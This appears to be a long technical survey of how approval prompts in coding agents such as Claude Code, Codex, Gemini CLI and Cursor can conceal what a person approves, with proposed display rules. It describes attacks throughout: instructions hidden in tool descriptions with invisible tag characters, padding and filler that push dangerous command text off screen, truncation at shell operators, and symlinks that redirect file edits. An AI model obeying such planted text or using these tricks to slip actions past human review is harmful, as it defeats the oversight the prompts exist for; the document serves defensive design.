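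Display errors can also appear later, when the program updates the screen. Many terminal interfaces do this by moving the cursor up by the number of rows they calculated and printing everything again. If the text took up one more row than calculated, the cursor stops a row too low, and an old line stays above the new text. The person may then read that line as part of the current dialog.

Ordinary emoji cause the same trouble. A family emoji made of three people and two zero-width joiners takes two columns in a terminal that combines them and six in one that draws the people separately. If the dialog assumes the wrong width, its right border will be four columns out of place. The error is only cosmetic, but developers see crooked borders so often that they have little reason to suspect an attack when one appears.

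The entry Ishikawa lists for Claude Code's August fix doesn't explain how padding with invisible characters worked. Blank characters can push text along a line, as tabs do. Zero-width characters don't move text, but they can use up a length limit counted in characters instead of columns.

Most of these errors disappear if the tool replaces every character in the detection set with a printable label before measuring the text. The label `\u{200B}`, for example, takes eight columns in every terminal. Emoji and Chinese text still need a width calculation. The prompt can reduce the risk of display errors there by omitting the right-hand border around the command and printing the answer choices after it with ordinary newlines, so that they can't overwrite the command.

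### Label, highlight, count or refuse

An inline label such as `[U+200B]` or `\u{200B}` shows where the character is and identifies it exactly. It also stops a bidirectional control from reordering the text, because the label replaces the control on screen. The earlier file name appears as `report\u{202E}txt.sh`, with its real extension, `.sh`, at the end. The `\u{...}` form fits the backslash notation from the previous section without ambiguity, since a typed backslash appears doubled and the closing brace marks the end of the number.

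Labels take up too much space when there are many of them. Each tag character needs nine columns, as in `\u{E0065}`, so 200 of them fill 1,800 columns, or 23 rows of an 80-column window, and could push the rest of the command out of view. The prompt can instead decode a run of tag characters into keyboard characters and show them as one block, marked as hidden text, in a style that the command can't produce. This loses no information and lets the person read the text that the model could read.

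Highlighting alone works badly for invisible characters. A zero-width character leaves nothing to colour, so the program has to insert a visible mark and colour that. If it uses the same mark for every invisible character, a file name with a joiner looks identical to the same name with a zero-width space. Colour also disappears when the prompt goes to a plain-text channel. Highlighting works better for visible look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic `а` in an otherwise Latin word, because labelling every Cyrillic letter would make Russian file names unreadable.

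Since 2021, GitHub has shown a warning banner above files that contain bidirectional controls, suggesting that the reader open the file in an editor that reveals them. A similar line in an approval prompt could give a count, such as "3 invisible characters". A count alone fails the display requirement, because two commands with three invisible characters in different places would still look the same. It is still useful above a labelled command, because a reader can miss one label in a long line but would find it hard to dismiss a count of 200 when they expected none.

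Refusal is practical for shell commands because the model can write these characters, like the carriage return, as printable escape sequences. In Bash 4.2 and later, and in zsh, it can write `$'safe\u200B.sh'`. PowerShell 6 and later use a backtick followed by `u{200B}`. The Bash 3.2 that comes with macOS doesn't support `\u`, but it accepts the character's three bytes in hexadecimal.

However, refusing every character in the detection set would block a lot of harmless work. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside common words to stop two letters from connecting. Several Indic scripts use both the non-joiner and the zero-width joiner to choose between letter forms. Some emoji need joiners or variation selectors, and developers often put emoji in commit messages. Tag characters also have a legitimate use: the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed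 by invisible tags.

Hebrew and Arabic file names usually need no invisible characters, because the letters have a built-in direction. People sometimes add a direction mark to make a name that mixes directions display properly, and word processors and phones may insert one without the user's knowledge. A prompt should therefore never reject a name merely because it runs from right to left.

These uses are good reasons to let a command run. They aren't reasons to leave a character undisplayed, because a stranger can also put a joiner into a file name. A sensible rule for shell commands is to refuse bidirectional controls, and tag characters outside a recognised flag, and to label everything else in the set. The last line of the earlier procedure then becomes:

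```
        a bidirectional control, or a tag
        character outside a flag emoji      ->  refuse the command
        any other character in the
        detection set                       ->  print \u{...} with its number
        anything else                       ->  print it unchanged
```

The exception for control characters applies here too. When a path goes to a tool without passing through a shell, the prompt should also label the characters that would otherwise be refused.

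Labeling the joiner and non-joiner mostly inconveniences people who write Persian or an Indic language, who would see an eight-column label in the middle of ordinary words. A tool with many such users could draw the two characters as different one-column marks, in a style reserved for the prompt. Combined emoji would appear as separate parts with labels between them, but a commit message containing them would still make sense.

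### Hidden text in tool descriptions

A user who connects an outside tool server may also have to approve its tools. The agent can show the tools' names and descriptions once and ask for permission, and the model then receives those descriptions on every later turn. Rashidi tested descriptions that contained a short, truthful sentence followed by an instruction written in tag characters.

The experiment tested eight ways to plant instructions in what a server sends, using a hostile server and a client that communicated over the real protocol. All eight reached the text that a client would pass to the model. A simple keyword filter, which looked for a commanding phrase together with a sensitive word such as "password", missed four of them and raised no false alarms on 25 harmless descriptions. Of the four it missed, only the tag-character version was also absent from the approval view.

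The approval view in this test was a small function that removed invisible characters, not a real agent's dialog, so it was bound to hide the tag characters. The finding therefore depends on the argument that a model receives every code point, whether or not a font can draw it. Rashidi got the same result with three Python libraries for building servers, which makes a fault in one library unlikely, but the display happens in the client, which none of the libraries controls. The paper also counts 32 matching results, although three libraries and eight techniques make 24 combinations.

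The test ended when the text arrived, so it didn't check whether a model would obey it. The hidden-text study mentioned earlier found that models with tools could decode such characters, which makes the danger plausible. But neither result gives a success rate for an attack through a tool description.

Rashidi asks clients to show a placeholder for any character that the display can't draw, or to reject the description. The paper gives the example of web browsers, which show an empty box when a font lacks a character. Browsers don't normally do that for tag characters, because the Unicode standard specifies that they should be invisible. A client therefore has to check for tag characters itself instead of relying on its display software to show a box.

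In July 2026 Rashidi knew of no mainstream client that did this. In *The Invisible Payload*, a blog article about the paper, Daniel Vaughan concludes that Codex CLI's approval dialog would hide the text as well. He infers this from the paper and reports no test of the dialog, so what Codex displays remains unknown. He also notes that users of Codex version 0.143.0 can install a hook that scans each tool call for tag characters, but the hook receives the call's arguments, not the tool's description. By the time it runs, the model has already read the hidden text.

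Tool descriptions in Claude Code can now hold more hidden text. On 8 October 2026, the limit for descriptions that the model finds through a tool search rose from 2,048 to 16,384 characters. The next day, Anthropic raised the default limit for descriptions that the model receives at the start from 2,048 to 4,096. Longer descriptions have legitimate uses, but even the smaller limit leaves room for several paragraphs of invisible text.

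The client should refuse tool descriptions that contain tag characters outside a flag, rather than label them. The supplier can quickly rewrite the description, and the user loses nothing that worked properly. The client should label other invisible characters, as it does in commands. It should also ask for approval again when a description changes, because the protocol lets a server send a new description under an approved tool's name without a second approval. Rashidi proposes that the client keep a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved text, and compare it each time.

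### Names that people choose from a list

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code loads skills and custom commands. Claude Code no longer offers a skill or command if its file or folder name contains `<`, `>`, or hidden, direction-changing or blank-like characters, until someone renames the file or folder. It also ignores a name declared inside a skill's file if that name contains any of these characters.

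Strict rules are easiest to apply to names. The user picks a skill by its name, so if two names look the same, the user can pick the wrong skill even though both names display cleanly. Renaming a file is easy, and unlike a command, the name doesn't have to match something that already exists elsewhere. The phrase "blank-like" suggests that the rule also covers characters outside the "Format" category, such as the Hangul filler, but the entry doesn't list them. It doesn't mention an exception for joiners either, so a skill with a Persian name or a family emoji in its name may disappear from the menu.

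Claude Code treats descriptions differently. Since 11 August it has sanitized and labelled the descriptions of skills that it copies from a user's claude.ai account. The changelog doesn't list what the sanitizing removes. Cleaning a description is less risky than cleaning a name, because nobody uses the description to identify what will run.

Names reach the model as well as the menu, which may be why the rule includes `<` and `>`: programs often use those signs to mark off sections of a model's instructions. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), published in February, describes a high-severity flaw involving folder names in OpenClaw. The program put the path of its working folder into the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, without cleaning it first. A folder name with newlines, bidirectional controls or zero-width characters could break up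 those instructions and add new ones. Starting OpenClaw in such a folder was enough to cause this, even if the user approved no commands.

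## How much of a long command must be visible before it can be approved?

A command of 2,000 ordinary characters fills 25 rows of an 80-column terminal, and the traditional terminal window has only 24. If the approval prompt adds a heading above the command and a question and three answer choices below it, each on its own row, the total is 30 rows. The heading and the first 400 characters of the command scroll off the screen, leaving the person with the last 1,600 characters and the option to approve.

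If the agent prints to the terminal's normal screen, the missing rows move into the scrollback, the terminal's store of earlier lines, and the person can scroll up to them. Full-screen programs usually draw on a separate screen that keeps no scrollback, so the person can see the missing rows only if the program provides its own scrolling.

### How parts of a command go missing

An attacker can exploit the scrolling. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* ("HITL" stands for "human in the loop") gives more detail on the filler attack that Weng describes. Filler placed after the dangerous part pushes it above the top of the window. The attacker can also put harmless text before the dangerous part, so someone who jumps back to the start sees only that text. A command of 6,000 characters fills 75 rows, more than three windows, so its middle isn't visible from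 either the start or the end.

In the company's example, from August 2025, Claude Code drew only a thin line around a long command of mostly harmless-looking text. The researchers found the dialog in Copilot Chat, an extension for the editor VS Code, easier to recognise, but they only compared screenshots and didn't test with users. A clearer border also wouldn't show the missing rows.

Blank space can hide part of a command, just as filler text can. The security company Tracebit found this problem in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, within two days of its release in June 2025. If a command contained a long run of blank characters and produced some output, Gemini CLI didn't show anything after the blanks.

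Tracebit's demonstration hid part of a command that was already running, with no approval prompt. The user had allowed `grep`, a search program, for the rest of the session, and Gemini CLI's loose allowlist check accepted a longer command that merely began with `grep`. Blanks in that command kept the rest of it off the screen as it ran. Version 0.1.14, which Google released on 25 July 2025, shows the whole command and prompts the user about the other programs in it.

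Tracebit also examined Codex and Claude and found neither vulnerable. It attributes this to their stricter command parsing and to models that were harder to mislead, so the result is weak evidence of how either tool would have displayed the blanks. Claude Code needed its own fix for padding a year later.

Some tools cut a command at a fixed length. In August 2025, a user of Cursor 1.5.1 complained in the forum post *Chat Sidebar- Agent suggest command* that the editor now showed only one line of each suggested command. The previous version had wrapped the text, so the user could check the parameters of a web request before approving it.

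Cursor has also truncated entries in its allowlist, the list of commands that can run without approval. *Allowlist visually truncates long commands* reported this for version 1.4.2 in August 2025, and *Allowlist still visually truncates long commands* reported it again for version 2.6.22, built in March 2026. A reply to the later post confirms the bug and says entries are cut off after about 25 to 30 characters, with no way to see the rest. An entry that short can show `docker compose exec web` but hardly any of the command that runs inside the container. A user's *Bug Report* says that in version 2.4.31 the command field was empty but the "Run" and "Skip" buttons still appeared.

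Other tools fold a command after its first line. The shell ignores a line that begins with `#`, so if a command starts with such a comment, the user may see a reassuring sentence and none of the text that the shell will execute. Before version 2.1.113 of 17 April 2026, Claude Code did not show such commands in full in its transcript, the running record of the session. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) describes the change as "closing a UI-spoofing vector". The entry covers the transcript but doesn't mention the approval prompt.

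Codex shortened its record in a similar way. *Agent IDE* (2025), a copy of the Codex source code, contains a September 2025 change by Jeremy Rose. After the person decides, the record keeps only the first line of a multi-line command, followed by "...", and cuts a very long line at 80 characters. A short record is convenient, but the person may later need the full command to find out what they allowed.

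A truncated command is most misleading when the cut comes at a shell operator. In Bash, `&&` joins two commands so that the second runs only if the first succeeds. In *Approval only showing start of command*, a Codex user on macOS reports that the approval prompt seemed to stop at this operator. The user tested this with a command that activated a Python environment and then printed a sentence. The prompt showed only the activation, but the sentence appeared in the output. The expanded record of the run stopped at the same place, so it would not have revealed the second command either.

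This is one user's test, and the post gives no version number. An automated support agent replied that it was a known limitation, which is weak confirmation. But a cut at `&&` is more worrying than a cut at 80 characters. The remaining text, `. .venv/bin/activate`, is a complete command, so it doesn't look unfinished the way a line that stops mid-word does.

### Getting 2,000 characters onto the screen

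Wrapping a long command instead of cutting it to one line keeps all of it visible if the window is large enough. At 120 columns, the 2,000-character command takes 17 rows, and the whole prompt fits in 22 rows. At 80 columns, the prompt no longer fits, and wrapping alone brings back the scrolling problem.

A long command has to wrap at the exact width of the window instead of between words, because many word-wrapping functions drop the spaces at a break (Python's `textwrap` does so by default), so a command with one space there looks the same as a command with two. Spaces at the end of a line also need a visible mark. In Bash, a backslash at the very end of a line joins that line to the next. If a space follows the backslash, the command ends there and the next line runs as a separate command.

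An approval prompt that grows with its text can also push its buttons out of reach. *UI Issue*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, describes a popup in which long "always allow" options took up so much room that this could happen to the Submit button. People can't approve anything by mistake if they can't reach the button, but the layout should still reserve rows for the answer choices and give the command the remaining space.

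With those rows reserved, the tool can show the command in a pager, a view that displays long text one screen at a time. In the 24-row window, the heading, the question and the choices take five rows, and a line such as "rows 1–18 of 25" takes one more. The first page then holds 1,440 characters and the second holds the remaining 560.

Several agents have some way of helping people review long requests. According to OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, a comparison based largely on source code, Ctrl+A in Codex opens the pending request in a full-screen view. By late April 2026, Claude Code let people scroll through dialogs too tall for the terminal with the keyboard or mouse wheel, according to changelogs-info's *claude code*. Google's *Making the terminal beautiful one pixel at a time* describes header lines in Gemini CLI that stay in place during a tool confirmation, which helps people keep track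 of what they are being asked. Gemini CLI's list of keyboard shortcuts also includes Ctrl+S, which turns off truncation and prints long responses in full to the scrollback, though the entry doesn't mention commands.

The weakness is that people can usually approve a command without reading the rest. In the version of Codex that OpenOxide describes, pressing Y approves the request at once, and nothing suggests they must open the full-screen view first. People in a hurry will skip it. The tool can prevent this by withholding the approve option until every row has been on screen. Some people will hold down Page Down until the option appears, but they will at least know there was more to read.

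In Codex, Rose's change moved the command out of the dialog and into the conversation above, leaving only the reason for the request and the instructions in the dialog. A long command no longer took room from the choices, but part of it could be off the screen while the person decided whether to approve it. The later code that OpenOxide describes shows the command in the dialog again.

An interface could also show both ends of the command and state how many characters are missing from the middle. The 24-row window has room for the first 720 characters, a line that reads "560 characters hidden", and the last 720. The user can see that text is missing, but this approach fails the display requirement because two commands that differ only in those 560 characters look the same. It also hides the middle, where Checkmarx's two-sided padding would put the malicious text.

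Showing only the start and end of a long command works better where nobody has to decide anything. Since 9 November 2026, Anthropic has shortened background commands over 1,000 characters this way in the notices it gives the model about them, to save context space. No approval depends on those notices. A user's command history can use the same short form if one keypress opens the full text.

For padding made of spaces, a better remedy is to shorten it, which a tool can do without losing information. The notation from the earlier procedures could include a mark such as `\s{1900}` for 1,900 spaces in a row. A 2,000-character command with 1,900 spaces in the middle would then fit on two rows, and the reader would have good reason to question the spaces. The number must be exact, because spaces inside quotation marks are part of the data. A tool can also replace a run of empty lines with a single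 row that reads "lines 5–304 empty" in the margin, where the command's text cannot appear.

The tool should leave ordinary indentation alone, so the mark might start at 20 spaces. The mark doesn't help with filler made of words. The tool could also fold comments, since the shell ignores them, but it would have to recognise them exactly as the shell does. For example, a `#` inside quotation marks doesn't start a comment.

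Checkmarx suggests limiting the length of the dialog, but concedes that this is not a substantial defence by itself. A character limit doesn't reliably control how much fits on the screen. Twenty-five lines with one letter each come to only 49 characters, including the line breaks, but need as many rows as the 2,000-character command. Claude Code has used a character limit for links that open the program with a prompt already filled in. changelogs-info records the limit as 5,000 characters, with a "scroll to review" warning for long prompts. A prompt of that length can take up 63 rows at 80 columns, so the protection comes mostly from the warning. For an approval prompt, the tool should count rows after escaping and wrapping the command.

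| Method in the 24-row window | What the person sees of the 2,000 characters | Can two different commands look the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping alone | The last 1,600, until they scroll | Yes, if they differ only in the first 400 |
| Pager | 1,440 on one page and 560 on the next | No, if both pages appear before approval |
| Both ends with a count | The first 720 and the last 720 | Yes, if they differ only in the middle 560 |
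| Collapsed spaces with a count | More than before, if there are long runs of spaces | No, but the text may still not fit |
| Limit of one screen | A refusal | No, because nothing too long can run |

### Refusing a call that the person cannot read

Claude Code's strictest rule applies to tool calls it has already blocked. In its auto mode, an automatic check decides whether calls may run. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.88* notes that commands denied in this mode appear in a list under `/permissions`, where the user can review them. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has prevented users from approving any call in that list that they can't read in full, "including one the terminal is too short to show".

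Ishikawa (2026) describes an earlier, milder rule in *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates*. Since 18 August, the permission dialog has not offered "don't ask again" when it can't fully display the content, though the person may still be able to approve the call once. Codex has a comparable rule in a change titled *fix: truncate long approval prefixes when rendering*. Its "don't ask again" option covers every later command that starts with the same words, and Codex drops the option if those words contain a line break.

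It makes sense to be stricter as the consequences grow. Approving a partly visible command once creates a risk for one run. With "don't ask again", the person also allows future commands that no prompt will show. A call on the blocked list has already failed an automatic check that the person is about to overrule, so an incomplete view is hard to justify. Anthropic's entry doesn't give its reasons or extend the October rule to ordinary approval prompts.

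The rule prevents both kinds of padding from working, because a call that is too long to fit in the window can no longer be approved from the list. The result also depends on the window's size, so the same call may pass on a large monitor and fail in an editor's small terminal panel. The person can enlarge the window, which is reasonable, or shrink the font until everything fits, which satisfies the rule but makes the command harder to read. It is unclear from the entry whether scrolling through a call counts as reading it, though the wording about a short terminal suggests that it doesn't.

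### Here-documents and generated scripts

Many harmless commands in ordinary prompts would fail a rule like this because they are long. Agents often create files with a here-document, shell syntax that passes the lines below a command to that command as input. For example, a command that begins with `cat > report.md << 'EOF'` writes everything up to a line containing only `EOF` into `report.md`. The 24-row window has 19 rows for the command, and the `cat` and `EOF` lines take two of them. That leaves 17 lines for the report, which is too few for almost any real document.

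Generated scripts have the same problem. A model may pass an entire Python program to `python3 -c` to avoid creating a file. If the tool refuses such commands, the agent stops each time, and some users will respond by turning approval off, which would show them less than a truncated prompt did.

Displaying everything can also slow the program down. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 2.1.326, from November 2026, for a screen that froze for seconds when the permission prompt showed a long new file. The same release stopped very long Bash and PowerShell commands from freezing the session, though the notes don't identify the display as the cause. A pager that formats only the visible page would avoid most of the display work, but the program would still need to check the whole string for characters it refuses.

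A long script is often easier to review as a file than inside a shell command. The model can write the script with its file-editing tool, and once the person approves it there, the shell command can be as short as `python3 migrate.py`. The person still has just as much to read, but gets a stable view and can search the text in an editor. Because the short command doesn't show the file's contents, the coding tool should check before running it that the script hasn't changed since the person approved it, for example by comparing a hash of the file.

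Checkmarx recommends splitting long commands into several smaller dialogs and keeping the program separate from its arguments. Splitting works well for commands joined by `&&`, because the tool can ask for approval of one command, run it, and ask about the next only if it succeeds. It works less well for a here-document, because approving half a document isn't useful. Splitting can also break commands that depend on each other, because a variable set in one shell is gone if the next command starts in a new one. Each piece may also look harmless on its own even when the combination is harmful, as when one command copies a password file into a project folder and a later one uploads the folder.

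When a tool refuses a long command, it should give the model a hint on how to rewrite it. Claude Code already does this for certain dangerous `rm` commands when the user has chosen to bypass permission prompts. Since 22 October 2026, in the desktop app and VS Code, it has denied these commands at once and returned a hint, so that an unattended session can continue. For a long command, the hint could suggest putting the text in a file or sending the steps separately.

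The following procedure combines these remedies for an ordinary approval prompt:

```
to ask about a pending command:
    escape the command, and collapse long runs of spaces with a count
    wrap it at the exact width of the window
    reserve rows for the heading, question and answer choices

    if the command fits in the remaining rows:
        offer "yes", "no" and, where suitable, "don't ask again"
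    if it needs two to five pages:
        show it in a pager, with the row numbers on every page
        offer only "no" until every row has been on the screen
        then offer "yes" for this run only
    if it needs more than five pages:
        refuse it, and ask the model to use a file or smaller steps

    if the window changes size before the person answers, start again
```

The five-page limit is arbitrary, and a team that reviews long database scripts might raise it. In the 24-row window, five pages hold 90 rows, or 7,200 characters without line breaks. The 2,000-character command takes two pages, so the person has to press one extra key.

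The procedure starts again when the window is resized, because a narrower window needs more rows. A prompt that fitted at 120 columns may lose its first lines at 80 while the approve option is still active. An agent that forwards its prompts to a chat channel can't tell how many rows a phone will show or whether the person has scrolled through them. It can send the whole command followed by the question, but if the chat service cuts or folds long messages, the agent should accept only a denial there and accept approval only in the terminal.

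## What must a prompt for a file edit show?

An agent's own editing tool changes files without using a shell. In Claude Code, the tool call contains a path, the text to replace and the new text, with an option to replace every occurrence. Claude Code works out what the file would contain after the edit and shows the person a diff, which marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. The path appears above the diff, and a few unchanged lines show where the change falls in the file.

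An approval prompt for a command displays a string the program already holds, but a diff is computed and deliberately omits most of the file, so edits need an adjusted display requirement. Someone who has the old file and the prompt should be able to reconstruct the new file exactly and know where on the disk it will go. The diff can therefore omit unchanged lines, which are in the old file, but not any part of a changed line.

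### A link in place of a file

A symbolic link is a file that holds the path of another file, and a program that writes to the link normally changes the other file. Git stores links along with ordinary files, so a repository can include a link named `project_settings.json` that points to a file in the user's home folder.

The security company Wiz tried this on six coding assistants and published the results as *GhostApproval* on 8 July 2026. The link led to a sensitive file, such as the list of keys that allow login to the machine, and the repository contained instructions to change the "settings". All six assistants followed the link and wrote to the sensitive file, but they differed in what they showed the person beforehand.

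| Assistant | What the person saw before the write | Status when Wiz published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A question naming `project_settings.json` | Versions from 2.1.173 resolve the link and warn about sensitive files |
| Cursor | A diff labelled with the link's path | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A dialog naming the link's path | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Nothing, with an "Undo" button afterwards | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
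| Windsurf | Nothing, with "Accept" and "Reject" afterwards | No fix announced |
| Augment | Nothing | No fix announced |

A better path display would have helped only in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, because the other agents didn't ask before writing. Windsurf's buttons looked like an approval prompt but worked as an undo. An undo may come too late, because a shell reads its startup file whenever someone opens a new terminal, and many development servers reload a file as soon as it changes.

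Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42 as the affected version, but Anthropic told Wiz that the edit dialog had included a symlink warning since 2.1.32. Both could be right if the warning covered only some symlinks.

Wiz doesn't report how many times it ran each test, and it didn't study whether users noticed anything. The tests are good evidence of what the dialogs displayed, but not of how many people would have approved the edit. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so one of the six products belongs to Wiz's parent company. Wiz still rated the flaw in that product critical.

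Wiz emphasizes that the model's reasoning in Claude Code identified the file as a configuration file for the shell zsh, while the prompt showed only the link. (The post also attributes the same sentence of reasoning to Augment, so one of the two quotations may be misplaced.) A fix shouldn't depend on the model noticing the link, though, because the operating system can give the agent program the real path either way.

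### Show the resolved path

Wiz recommends resolving links before displaying the prompt, warning when the result is outside the project, and never writing before the person has approved. Slides from UT Austin explain why the program has to resolve the path before comparing it with the project folder. In their example, `/repo/exports/latest` links to `/private/payroll`, but a check on the unresolved path accepts it because it begins with `/repo`.

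For an edit prompt, the steps are:

```
to show the target of an edit:
    resolve the requested path, following every link and every ".."
    if it cannot be resolved, refuse the edit
    print the resolved path in full, with hidden characters escaped
    if the requested path was different, print that too
    if the resolved path is outside the project, say so on its own line

after approval:
    confirm that the path still leads to the same place, then write
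```

The resolving step can go wrong when a link points to a file that doesn't exist yet. Many functions that test whether a file exists return false for such a link, so a program may treat the link's name as an ordinary new file and end up creating the missing file where the link points. The comparison with the project folder can also go wrong if the program compares the paths as plain text, because `/repo-backup` begins with `/repo` but is a different folder.

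The prompt should show the resolved path first, because the write goes there. It should show that path in full, since a project can contain a dozen files named `config.json` and a tab that shows only the name doesn't distinguish them. Printing the requested path as well helps the person connect the edit with the task.

A link named `notes.txt` can lead to `.git/config`, which can make Git run other programs. The warning about files outside the project won't catch this, because `.git/config` is inside it. The resolved path shows where the link leads, but a tool should also mark files that can make other programs run.

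Resolving a path doesn't reveal a hard link, which is a second name for the same file, because neither name points to the other. Git doesn't store hard links, so a repository can't deliver one by itself, but a command the person approved earlier could create one. The program can check how many names a file has and mention it when there is more than one.

Claude Code's current rules are stricter than the steps above in one respect. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, the editing tools reject a path that is itself a link and direct the model to the link's target. If a folder in the path is a link and the write would land outside the working directories, the prompt shows the resolved path. The tools check the location again when they open the file.

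Shell commands can also write through links. On 1 October 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles a shell command that would write through a link committed in the repository. If the write would land on a sensitive file or outside the project, the prompt names the destination and waits for a person's decision. A setting added on 30 October blocks the file tools from using any path outside the working directories, even in modes that skip prompts.

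Zed, another code editor, takes a milder approach. A change titled *agent: Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project* makes its agent ask before following a symlink that points outside the project.

Automatic allow and deny rules should also check the resolved path. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that let Claude Code reach a file through a symlink even after the user had denied access to it. Claude Code now applies a deny rule if either the symlink's path or the resolved path matches, and an allow rule only if both match.

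### Hidden characters in the changed lines

The characters that can mislead in a command can also appear in a diff. If an edit adds or removes only a zero-width space, the old and new lines look the same, and the person may take the change for a harmless quirk of the tool. Many diff views colour the changed words within a line, but this doesn't reveal the character.

Bidirectional controls can make new code appear different from what it actually is. *What's new and improved in Visual Studio Code 1.62* (2021) gives the example `transferBalance(5678,6776,4321,"USD")`, which contains two of these controls and has a comment labelling the numbers as sender, recipient and amount. If the controls enclose the second and third numbers, software that applies them shows `1234,6776` instead of `6776,4321`, so both the recipient and the amount on screen are wrong.

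A prompt should label these characters in file contents but not block them as it would in a shell command. A translation file may need direction marks, and a test for a text editor may need a directional override. Source code can usually represent these characters as escape sequences, so the model can offer to make that change, but the person may have good reasons for keeping the file as it is.

The prompt should also label hidden characters in removed lines. Without those labels, an edit that removes a hidden character looks as pointless as one that adds it.

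### What VS Code highlights by default

VS Code gained most of its protection in late 2021, after the publication of Trojan Source, an attack that uses direction controls to disguise source code. Version 1.62 turned on the special display of direction controls by default. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) recommends VS Code for viewing files that contain them.

The next version also began highlighting uncommon invisible characters and letters that resemble ASCII ones, as Microsoft's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) describes. In folders the user hasn't marked as trusted, it highlights every non-ASCII character. Microsoft warns that the feature can't catch all spoofing, partly because the result depends on fonts and language settings, and recommends reviewing unfamiliar code in the untrusted mode.

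That advice works poorly for coding agents. People normally trust a folder before letting an agent work in it, so the strictest highlighting is usually off by the time the agent proposes an edit.

Microsoft (2022) then relaxed the default to reduce false alarms. VS Code no longer highlights invisible or ambiguous characters where the surrounding text is visibly in a non-ASCII script. People who write Russian or Persian therefore see fewer unnecessary highlights, but a stray zero-width space in a Russian comment can go unmarked.

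Comments and strings also have their own settings. Microsoft's *Interface IUnicodeHighlightOptions* lists three values for each: on, off, or on only in untrusted folders. Users can check the values in their own copy with the command "Preferences: Open Default Settings (JSON)", which Microsoft's *Default settings reference* describes.

These defaults protect an edit prompt only if the agent displays it in VS Code's editor. Claude Code's VS Code extension opens a proposed change in a diff tab, where the highlighting should apply. The terminal version can use the same diff viewer when it is connected to VS Code, but a diff it draws in the terminal doesn't get the editor's highlighting. Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity are built on VS Code's code and probably inherit the highlighting, but their makers can change the defaults.

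### White space and line endings

Python uses indentation to decide which lines belong to a loop. In this fragment, the program archives every report and then deletes the folder:

```
for name in old_reports:
    archive(name)
delete(folder)
```

If an edit indents the last line by four spaces, the program deletes the folder after archiving the first report. VS Code's diff editor treats that line as unchanged when `diffEditor.ignoreTrimWhitespace` is on, because the setting ignores spaces and tabs added or removed at the start or end of a line. *Visual Studio Code settings.json* (Roemie, 2022), a user's published configuration, turns it on. Ignoring indentation is useful when reviewing a reformatted file, but an approval prompt should never do it, whatever the user has chosen for other diffs. The prompt should also mark spaces and tabs differently, because a Makefile normally needs a tab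 where eight spaces would look the same.

Changes to line endings are harder to show well. Switching a file from Unix to Windows line endings changes every line. A diff that ignores line endings hides the switch, which usually breaks a shell script. A diff that includes them shows the whole file as removed and added again, and an edit to the text of one line is easy to miss among 240 rewritten lines. The tool can state the switch once, as in "line endings: Unix to Windows on all 240 lines", and then show the remaining changes as if the endings matched. If only some line endings change, the tool has to mark those lines individually.

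Some programs add a byte order mark (U+FEFF), an invisible character that identifies the encoding, to the start of a file. Many editors indicate it only in a status bar. If the mark comes before a script's opening `#!`, Linux does not recognise the line that names the interpreter. The diff should show the mark, as it should any other invisible character.

### Long lines and folded sections

Developers often compress JavaScript for the web into a single line. Suppose that line has 300,000 characters and an agent changes a 30-character web address in the middle. An ordinary diff prints the whole line twice, which takes 7,500 rows of an 80-column terminal. The tool can instead print only the old and new addresses between two counts, such as "181,200 unchanged characters" and "118,770 unchanged characters". Unlike the shortened commands in the previous section, this loses no information, because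 the omitted text is already in the old file.

Added text has no such backup. A diff tab that scrolls sideways may show only the start of an added line, and a long run of spaces can push the rest past the right edge. The prompt should wrap added lines and shorten long runs of spaces, showing exactly how many there are, as it would in a command.

A tool can fold unchanged lines under a label such as "212 unchanged lines", but folding an added or removed line conceals part of the edit. A new file consists entirely of added lines, so a long one needs the pager described earlier. When a tool replaces an entire existing file, the prompt must show the removed lines as well as the new contents.

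When an edit replaces every occurrence of a string, the prompt should show every replacement, not just one followed by "and 39 more". Renaming `port` to `socket` throughout a file can also turn `import` into `imsocket`, and the person would notice only if that replacement were on screen.

Claude Code's VS Code extension has offered accept and reject buttons under each change since 17 September 2026. This makes a long diff easier to review, but the accepted parts may form a file that the model never proposed. Someone who accepts a call to a new function and rejects the function itself ends up with a broken program. Showing the combined result before writing the file would help.

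*Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a panel, new in early September, that opens with `/diff` and shows changes across files. A panel like this is useful for reviewing changes after the agent has finished, but it can't replace the approval prompt for an edit that takes effect immediately.

### File permissions

A file also has permissions, which determine who can read it and whether the system will run it as a program. When only the executable setting changes, a Git diff shows `old mode 100644` and `new mode 100755` but no added or removed lines. An edit panel that shows only added and removed lines would display nothing for this change.

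An editing tool can change a file's permissions by accident. Many programs save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the original. Unless the program copies the old permissions, a script may stop being executable, or a private file may become readable by other users of the machine. The prompt should therefore show any permission change on its own line, in words as well as numbers.

Git's mode also identifies symbolic links, which have the mode `120000`. Git treats the path a link points to as the link's contents, so if a diff panel leaves out the mode, a new link looks like an ordinary text file whose only line is a path.

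### Previews that simulate an edit

Agents can also edit files through the shell, often with `sed`, an old Unix program that changes text according to short instructions. Its `-i` option makes it change the file itself instead of printing the result. Suppose the file `app.conf` contains `port=80` and `timeout=1800`, and the model proposes this command:

```
sed -i 's/80/8080/' app.conf
```

The instruction replaces the first "80" on each line. The port becomes 8080, as intended, but the timeout becomes 180800. Someone who reads only the command could easily miss the timeout change, but a diff would make it obvious.

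Until 22 October 2026, Claude Code showed such commands as simulated file edits. Since then, it has shown them in the standard Bash prompt and run them as written. Users can also no longer undo these edits with `/rewind`, which returns files to an earlier point in the session but doesn't restore edits made through Bash.

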